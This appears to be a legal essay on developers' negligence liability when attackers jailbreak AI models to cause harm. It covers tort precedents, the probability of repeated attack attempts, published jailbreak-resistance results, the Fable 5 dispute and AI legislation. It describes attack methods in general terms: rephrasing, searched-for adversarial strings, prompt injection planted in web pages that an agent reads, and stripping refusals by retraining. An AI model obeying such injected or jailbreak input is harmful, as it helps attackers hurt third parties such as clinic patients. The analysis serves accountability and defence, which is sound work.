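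Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims. Aeroplanes had crashed into houses before, and airlines had usually accepted responsibility for people on the ground. He said society expects airport screening to protect those people as well as passengers. New York courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's conduct, but they make exceptions for defendants whose relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim leaves them best placed to prevent the harm. *Judge Allows 9/11 Suits Against Airlines* (Associated Press, 2003) reported that he concluded hijacking and crashing a jetliner was a "foreseeable risk".

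The claim against Boeing is even closer to a claim about a failed safeguard. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re September 11 Litigation*, the claimants alleged that Boeing's planes were defective because they lacked cockpit doors that could keep hijackers out. Boeing argued that the terrorists' crimes had broken the chain of causation. Hellerstein let this claim go forward too, but he ruled only on whether the claims could proceed. The death and injury suits later settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines or Boeing had been careless.

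He also set limits on liability. In a 2009 ruling in *In re September 11 Litigation*, he dismissed claims that American Airlines should pay for damage to the second tower, which a United Airlines plane had hit. American had not screened the passengers on that flight. FindLaw's *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation* explains that American could foresee the risks of its own plane being hijacked but not those of a second hijacking. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* describes a later ruling that United owed no duty over a building hit by debris from one of the towers. By the same reasoning, if an attacker practiced a jailbreak on one developer's chatbot and the same technique then worked on a competitor's, the first developer would probably not be liable for what the attacker did with the competitor's chatbot.

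### Which comparison fits a failed safeguard?

A safeguard against jailbreaks, like a security checkpoint for weapons, exists because some people will try to get past it. The fertiliser companies had installed nothing comparable. V has no contract with the developer, just as the people in the towers had none with the airline. A developer that hosts the model also runs the system throughout the attack and can refuse service, as an airline can refuse a passenger.

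The frequency of earlier attacks also favours V. The court in the World Trade Center case could list only a handful of incidents over fifty years, whereas attackers constantly try to jailbreak popular chatbots, and developers employ people to try the same before release.

The developer can reply that the hijackers used the airline's own plane as the weapon, while in three of the four test cases the attacker takes code away and uses it elsewhere. The developer loses control of the code at that point, just as the manufacturer lost control of its fertiliser. How much this helps the developer probably depends on what the model supplied. The attacker still has to turn general programming advice into a weapon, but a working program written to break into a clinic's records is much closer to a finished bomb.

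Airlines also operated under detailed security rules, which made it easier to say what society expected of them. Developers have fewer such rules. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect many American courts to let juries hear claims over inadequate safeguards against misuse. They note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable shootings because judges thought it undesirable or unmanageable. They expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

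Section 449 looks at the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, whether or not the defendant had tried to deal with them. This avoids the odd result of treating a developer that built safeguards like an airline while letting one that built none escape liability like a fertiliser company. Van der Merwe and colleagues think existing law could plausibly make a company liable if it releases a powerful model without reasonably effective safeguards and someone uses it to create a destructive computer worm.

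The September 11 cases seem to be the better guide for a hosted chatbot, mainly because the developer controls the service and knows that attacks are routine. The fertiliser cases are better precedents for a model that the developer no longer controls.

### How precisely must the developer foresee the attack?

Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on how specifically the court describes it. It is almost certain that someone will get past a developer's safeguards, and fairly predictable that someone will get its chatbot to write code for attacking a hospital or clinic. But nobody could predict that a particular meaningless string would produce the code that corrupted V's records.

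The Oklahoma judge chose a narrow description of the harm when he decided that foreseeing fertiliser bombs in general was not enough. Hellerstein chose a broad one, holding that the defendants need not have predicted precisely how the harm would happen. Choi (2024) also favours the broad description in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He argues that the developer need only have been able to foresee the general nature of the harm, and compares malicious prompts to hijackings, which courts have sometimes found foreseeable.

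Two British accident cases show how hard it is to decide which harms count as foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a bath of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction then unknown to science threw the liquid over a worker. The worker lost, although it was foreseeable that a falling cover might splash somebody. A jailbreak that rewords a familiar trick seems closer to *Hughes*, while one that exploited a kind of weakness no researcher had imagined would be closer to *Doughty*.

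Sections 29 and 34 offer a more principled way to choose the description, because they tie it to the precaution the defendant failed to take. If V complains that the developer should have blocked a particular string, the relevant risk is that someone would use that string, which nobody could have foreseen. If V complains that the developer ignored thousands of failed attempts from one account, the relevant risk is that a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. V can still win even if the string is completely new, because monitoring is meant to catch attackers whose next input nobody can predict. But V would need evidence that monitoring would have stopped this attacker in time.

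Ramakrishnan points out that developers of general-purpose models have far more misuse to foresee than makers of specialised products, and find the risks harder to insure. The makers of an AI system for reading X-rays need to consider only misuse connected with X-rays, while a general-purpose model can help with an enormous range of wrongs. This is a good argument against making developers answer for every misuse, but it is weaker for hacking, which developers test for and specifically train their models to refuse. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far their liability should go.

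### What does a developer's candour prove?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published when the export controls of June 2026 began, Anthropic doubted that any provider could make a jailbreak-proof model. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. It had said much the same when it released the model.

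V could use this as an admission, because a company that predicted a successful attack can hardly call it unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such acknowledgements and researchers' warnings will tend to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable.

A developer could reply that, under the reasoning in the World Trade Center bombing case, its own pessimism about jailbreaks is irrelevant. The Third Circuit applied New Jersey's distinction between what a particular manufacturer actually expected (subjective foreseeability) and what a manufacturer could reasonably have anticipated given the industry's general experience (objective foreseeability). It held that only objective foreseeability counts, so evidence that the fertiliser companies knew of earlier bombs did not help the Port Authority.

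That reply works less well for AI. Anthropic was describing every provider, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has similarly doubted that prompt injection can ever be fully fixed. When leading companies, government experts and independent researchers agree that attacks will succeed, that is evidence of the industry's general experience.

A better argument for the developer is that foreseeing an attack doesn't make the developer careless, just as car manufacturers aren't careless merely because they know that people will die in their cars. If nobody can build a perfect safeguard, the failure of an imperfect one doesn't prove that the developer took too little care. Anthropic says in its statement that it tried to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and that it keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and shut down successful attacks.

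Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, although the public depends heavily on them to do so. Courts would discourage them further by treating a frank warning as proof of fault. A court should accept the warning as evidence that the attack was foreseeable, then decide whether the developer was careless by looking at its precautions, including whether they were adequate for a risk it knew it could not eliminate.

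### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Even an attack that nearly always fails becomes likely to succeed if people try it often enough. Suppose each try has a probability *p* of success and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *N* is 50,000, this comes to 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. On average, five of the 50,000 tries would succeed.

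| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |

V can use these figures to answer a developer who says that its safeguards block 99.99% of attacks. A developer that expects 50,000 attacks should also expect some to succeed, which would satisfy even Lord Reid's requirement that the later act be very likely. Better safeguards are still worth having, as the table shows. Cutting the success rate per try to a tenth reduces the chance of a breach in 50,000 tries from 99.3% to 39.3%, although the chance returns to 99.3% at 500,000 tries.

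Real tries are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of a success too high or too low. One problem is that *p* may be an average over very different models. For example, there might be a 10% chance that a model has a weakness that lets each try succeed with probability 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it has no such weakness and every try fails. The average chance per try is still 1 in 10,000, but 50,000 tries now have only about a 10% chance of producing a success, because no number of tries will work on a model without the weakness.

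The same caution applies to the finding in the *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, and at least one of fifty attempts would succeed almost 97% of the time. But the result could also mean that half the targets were quickly jailbroken and the other half would have resisted any number of attempts.

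Attackers also learn from their failures. Search software keeps the inputs that came closest to working and varies them, so the thousandth try may be far more likely to succeed than the first. A formula based on the early tries therefore gives too low a chance of success. After one attacker succeeds, others can copy the technique, and the number of successes can jump.

The developer can lower the attacker's odds by closing an account after a series of suspicious requests, or by training its classifiers on the failed attempts. An attacker who planned 50,000 tries may then get only 200, which gives a 2% chance of success if each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The developer therefore partly controls the number of tries, and if it allows unlimited attempts, it can't blame a high total on bad luck.

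A successful jailbreak may not hurt anyone. If one success in 1,000 leads to physical harm, the 50,000 tries have only about a 0.5% chance of injuring anyone. With 50 million tries, the chance returns to 99.3%. But some misuse of any product is nearly certain if enough people use it. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives can be sure that somebody will stab someone with one, and courts don't hold it liable for that alone. V can use the calculation to show that the attack was foreseeable, but must still persuade a court that the developer had a duty to guard against it and did too little.

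### The four test cases

The attacker's crime gives the developer the weakest defence when the attacker merely rephrased the request. That technique had been on public forums for months, so the developer should have foreseen it even on the narrow description that the Oklahoma judge used. Leaving known tricks unblocked is also careless precisely because attackers may try them, so under section 449 the developer can't escape liability by pointing to an attacker who did. It would have to argue, as the fertiliser manufacturers did, that it owed strangers no duty to prevent crimes with its product. That would be difficult, because it had trained the chatbot to refuse exactly this kind of request.

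V's claim over the searched-for attack could succeed or fail. V should base it on the weeks of suspicious traffic rather than on the developer's failure to block an unknown input. The claim would be weaker if the attacker had spread the attempts over hundreds of accounts, or had developed the string on a downloaded model and used it on the developer's service only once.

The planted instruction is the closest of the four to a hijacking, since an outsider takes over a system while it is carrying out an innocent person's task. This well-known danger is the main reason for limiting what such an agent can reach, so the attacker's crime should not protect the firm that connected the agent to the clinic's database. The developer is one step further away and can point to that firm's decision as well as the attacker's. That argument is weaker if the developer advertised the model to business customers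 as safe for this kind of work, because it should have expected someone to rely on the advertisement. Clear warnings about untrusted web pages would strengthen the argument.

American states may disagree about whether a developer is responsible when an attacker alters the model's weights. The Third Circuit described two New York decisions that would help the developer. In one, a purchaser had removed the safety guards from a machine, and the court held that the manufacturer was not responsible "however foreseeable that modification may have been". In the other, somebody put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves, killing a customer. The same kind of tampering had happened four years earlier, and tablets would have been harder to poison, but the court found that the manufacturer had no duty to design the product against criminals.

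New Jersey law is more favorable to V, because a manufacturer there can be liable for an objectively foreseeable alteration that it could have prevented or made less dangerous. But in a case about a space heater whose purchaser had removed the safety valves, the state's highest court left open whether there was a duty and ruled for the manufacturer on causation.

Choi thinks the developer's case is stronger when other people have retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original. That is convincing if the retraining taught the model something new. It is less convincing if the retraining only removed the refusals, because researchers have repeatedly shown that this takes little effort, and anyone who publishes weights should expect it. For V, then, the developer's main difficulty is lack of control rather than surprise, because it can't add precautions once the weights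 are public.

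## How robust must a model be?

Negligence law requires reasonable care, not safeguards that never fail. American judges often explain the difference with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

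B < P × L.

Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours because the harbour was busy. The owner therefore could not recover its whole loss.

Judges rarely have figures to put into the formula, and English judges weigh much the same factors without a formula. The formula is still useful here because, to apply it, V must name a specific safeguard that the developer left out and compare its cost with the harm it would have prevented.

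### A worked example

Suppose attackers make 200 serious attempts a year to get attack code from a chatbot. Of these, 2% succeed, and each success has a 5% chance of leading to harm. A new classifier would cost $5 million a year and cut the success rate to 0.5%. Successes would fall from four a year to one, which would prevent 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 harmful events a year, or about one every seven years.

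If each harmful event costs $10 million, the classifier saves an average of $1.5 million a year, less than the $5 million it costs the developer, so reasonable care doesn't require it. At $100 million per event, it saves $15 million and is required. But the classifier will also refuse some legitimate requests. If those refusals cost honest users $12 million a year, the total burden is $17 million, which exceeds the savings, and the developer can leave the classifier out.

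| Loss per harmful event | Average saving per year | Required at $5m? | Required at $17m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $1.5m | No | No |
| $100m | $15m | Yes | No |
| $200m | $30m | Yes | Yes |

The classifier becomes worthwhile at about $33 million per event if refusals cost nothing, and at about $113 million if they cost $12 million a year.

L should be the average loss across all the harms the classifier would prevent, because the same classifier protects everyone an attacker might hurt. V's own injury, which might be worth $10 million or less, is only one of those harms. If 95% of harmful events cost $10 million and the other 5% cost $1 billion, the average is $59.5 million. The classifier then saves about $8.9 million a year, mostly by preventing rare disasters that don't involve V.

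Counting refusals as part of the burden is more controversial. Courts normally count lost benefits to other people, such as the help an administrator loses when the model refuses to repair a clinic's software. V could object that the developer is weighing its customers' convenience against the bodily safety of a stranger who gets nothing from the product. Hand's formula treats a dollar of inconvenience and a dollar of injury alike, which many tort scholars think is a mistake.

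The developer also holds most of the evidence. It can count suspicious requests and refused customers in its own logs, while V has to obtain those records through the lawsuit. The 5% is the hardest figure to estimate, because it should include only harm that the attacker couldn't have caused just as easily with other tools.

### When the whole industry does the same

A developer may argue that its safeguards were as good as everyone else's. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radio receivers, they would have heard the weather forecast and sheltered, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that courts must decide what care requires because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged"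 in adopting a new device.

Industry custom is therefore evidence, but following it is not a defence. It helps V more than the developer when other companies have already blocked the technique that worked, as in the example of the rephrased request. If no company has blocked it, V can still win by showing that an affordable safeguard was available.

### How well do current models resist attack?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. If reasonable care required a model to have no universal jailbreak, none of those developers would have met the standard.

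The effort needed to jailbreak a model is a better measure of its robustness. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with an already public jailbreak. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

More capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. Capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. This is one of the most useful findings for V, because negligence depends on the developer's effort. If resistance had risen with capability, a developer could have blamed a weak safeguard on the state of the technology.

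But progress was uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Biological misuse was among the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. V's injury came from hacking, so a developer can't rely on its results for biology.

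Those times may also be falling. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The most detailed published figures on classifiers come from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid testers to look for one strategy that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

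| Classifier system | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which checked inputs and outputs separately | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |

The rates are rough because they are based on only two to thirteen vulnerabilities per system. The two-stage system is still more relevant to Hand's formula, because it matched the single classifier's resistance with less than a fifth of the computation. A final version also used signals from inside the model. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The final version flagged 0.05% of ordinary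 traffic, compared with the 0.38% that the first generation refused.

If a safeguard's refusal rate falls, reasonable care may require it even if it was too expensive a year earlier. In the worked example, if the $12 million cost of refusals fell in proportion to the refusal rate, it would be about $1.6 million. The total burden would then be $6.6 million, less than the $15 million that the classifier saves at $100 million per event.

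Paid testers can miss jailbreaks, though. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They also found that disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. One such attack cut a model's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. A successful jailbreak may therefore give the attacker less help than the unprotected model would, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that better ones will lower the model's performance less.

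Anthropic published cybersecurity test results when it launched Fable 5. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. The model also refused every request from one partner, who sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

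Fable 5's safeguards activated in just under 5% of sessions, usually passing the request to a less capable model. That rate isn't directly comparable with the other classifier's 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards covered most of biology and chemistry as well as hacking. An expert comparing two developers' refusal rates would need to check that both rates cover the same subjects and count the same unit.

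The expert would also want tests by people the developer doesn't pay. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is one example of how to run them. The researchers ran four types of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and had every apparent success judged again independently. The second check matters because an automated scorer can mistake a vague or useless answer for a successful attack.

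### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted the government.

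Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not explain the threat. Soon after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

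The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak had unlocked. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it saw, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic objected to a recall over one narrow jailbreak and said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

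Officials said the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior official said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say nobody knows how to build.

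Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the export rules with publicly available AI services in mind.

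Anthropic then tried the reported tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic called this routine defensive work at the edge of what its safeguards cover. That description is hard to reconcile with its published rules, under which exploit development is high-risk and Fable 5 should block the automatic generation of exploits. A claimant's lawyer would point out that a safeguard let through something the developer had chosen to block. The developer's best answer is that the failure gave an attacker no new capability.

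Hand's formula supports that answer up to a point, because refusing to write code that eight other models will write prevents little harm. But every developer could make this argument, and then none would have to block the code, even though together they could keep it from many attackers. *The T.J. Hooper* is a good reason not to let an industry excuse itself in this way. The comparison with other tools is most convincing when no AI developer controls those tools, as with free scanning software.

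By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also wrongly flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

If somebody had been hurt before the fix, V's lawyers would have wanted to tell the jury how quickly the fix came. US federal courts don't allow evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. They can allow it to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. A developer that claimed nobody could have blocked the technique might therefore have to explain the classifier it built in less than three weeks.

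The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce.

The government's reasons remain disputed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quoted an official who said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken the model. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offers another explanation,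 but Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

The episode is weak evidence of what reasonable care requires, because the government was trying to prevent future harm and did not have to prove that Anthropic had been careless. No court has tested the government's view of the jailbreak. In a negligence claim, more useful evidence would be what the technique enabled, which other tools could do the same, how soon Anthropic learned of it, and how much the fix hindered honest users.

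### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was partly about terminology, because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another dispute, days after the launch, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

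- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it.

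*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example jailbreak ratings: CJS-4 for a public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for a database attack copied from ordinary tutorials.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the severity level would be zero, because every security scanner already detects it and attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

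A court could use parts of the scale. Capability gain corresponds to the harm that a safeguard would prevent, and the other three axes help estimate how often an attack will succeed. The rule against lowering a score also makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing finding.

However, it would make a poor legal standard on its own because it grades jailbreaks, not developers' conduct. A careful company can suffer a CJS-4 jailbreak while a careless one has only minor ones. In the draft, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but it sets no deadline for the lower levels. The draft also covers only cybersecurity.

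Another problem is that the baseline of existing tools includes widely available AI models, so a jailbreak's score falls as competitors' safeguards get worse. The scale is also based on what attackers in general could do, whereas V's case depends on what this attacker could do. V's attacker would have failed without the model's output, but an assessor might still give the jailbreak CJS-0 if a free program the attacker had never heard of could have produced the same code.

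Finally, the companies writing the scale are potential defendants, who would apply it to themselves and can change it. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic measured its safeguards against its own policy, which required them to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. PC Gamer reported that the company later dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, partly because pausing alone would achieve little while other companies continued. A company is entitled to revise a voluntary policy, but if a court had adopted that policy as the legal standard, a defendant could change the standard used to judge it.

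The scale will probably be most useful as evidence of what a developer knew. If the developer's staff rated a jailbreak CJS-3 and left it unfixed for a month, V would hardly need an outside expert to show that the developer had recognised the danger.

### What legislation requires

Several recent laws deal with attacks on AI systems, but none sets a success rate that attackers must not exceed.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, one of the Act's two relevant provisions, applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and in medical devices. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must cover inputs designed to make the model err and tampering with training data. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed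 them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, and an agent that compares suppliers' prices probably isn't either.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more relevant to developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

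The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes further on jailbreaks. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and hostile retraining. The robustness required depends partly on how the company releases the model, so the Code treats published weights differently from a hosted service.

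California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can violate SB 53 by breaking its published commitments, but the law sets no minimum standard for how strong those commitments must be.

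New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that resembles negligence. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Harm to a single patient, V, falls well below the catastrophic thresholds, and in both states the attorney general, rather than V, enforces the law. The published documents could still help V in a negligence claim. If a developer promised in its framework to test for known jailbreaks every week and then stopped, V could use the promise as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable. A developer that complied fully with the statute could tell the jury so, but compliance doesn't usually prove that a defendant took enough care.

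An executive order of June 2026 asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has other tools if they don't take part. Ami Bera, a committee member, asked whether the government had the power to make the next developer come forward.

### Care after release

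A developer that hosts its model can keep changing the safeguards, so a court can examine its conduct up to the day of the injury. A patch that would once have been excessive may become urgent after someone publishes a new jailbreak. In the worked example, 2% of the 200 yearly attempts succeeded. If a published jailbreak raises that rate to 40%, successes go from 4 to 80 a year. At $10 million per harmful event, the expected annual loss rises from $2 million to $40 million, so every ten days the developer waits before blocking the technique adds about $1 million of expected harm.

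The developer has to know about an attack to react in time. Anthropic applies its 30-day data retention for Fable 5 to business customers too, because some attacks are spread across many requests and can't be detected from any single one. This reduces customers' privacy, so it counts as part of the burden in Hand's formula. Anthropic has promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and it invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks. A developer that invites reports and then doesn't read them would be in a worse position than one that had never heard of the problem.

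Closing the account might have been the easiest precaution against an attack that the attacker had to search for, but mistaken bans hurt honest security researchers, who send many of the same requests. In doubtful cases, a developer could instead slow the account down or check the user's identity.

Care after release also includes correcting safeguards that are too strict. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Starting strict and loosening later is sensible when the harm could be catastrophic, because a developer can undo a wrongful refusal more easily than an injury.

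Developers may also have to report serious incidents to the authorities:

| Rules | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

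A report sent after V's injury can't help V, but reports of earlier attacks might have led other developers to block the same technique.

None of this works on downloaded copies of a model, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has to take precautions before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but AISI reported in October 2026 that while this is effective in open biological models, the effect may not last through further training. If retraining would restore an ability that could kill many people, withholding the weights may be the only adequate precaution.

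A developer can also withhold a hosted model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company was facing growing criticism at the time from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been its closest allies.

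One company's pause doesn't make pausing a legal duty. Holding back a model deprives every user of its benefits, so the burden is very large. Hand's formula would require a pause only if the expected harm were even larger and no less burdensome safeguard would reduce it enough. But one company's pause does make it harder for a competitor to argue that commercial pressure forced it to release its model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that whether criminals can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. V's lawyers could quote that to any developer who blamed only the attacker.

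## Should developers be liable without proof of carelessness?

In the searched-for attack, the developer has blocked every publicly known jailbreak, but a skilled attacker still gets the code after weeks of trying. If reasonable monitoring would not have caught the attacker, V's negligence claim against the developer fails. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay anyway. A court or legislature could impose strict liability by treating powerful AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, or by treating the model as a product and holding the developer liable for defects in it.

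### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that developers create risks for people who have no dealings with them. A dissatisfied customer can pressure a developer by switching to a competitor, but V, who has never used a chatbot, cannot. If developers had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would have a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less.

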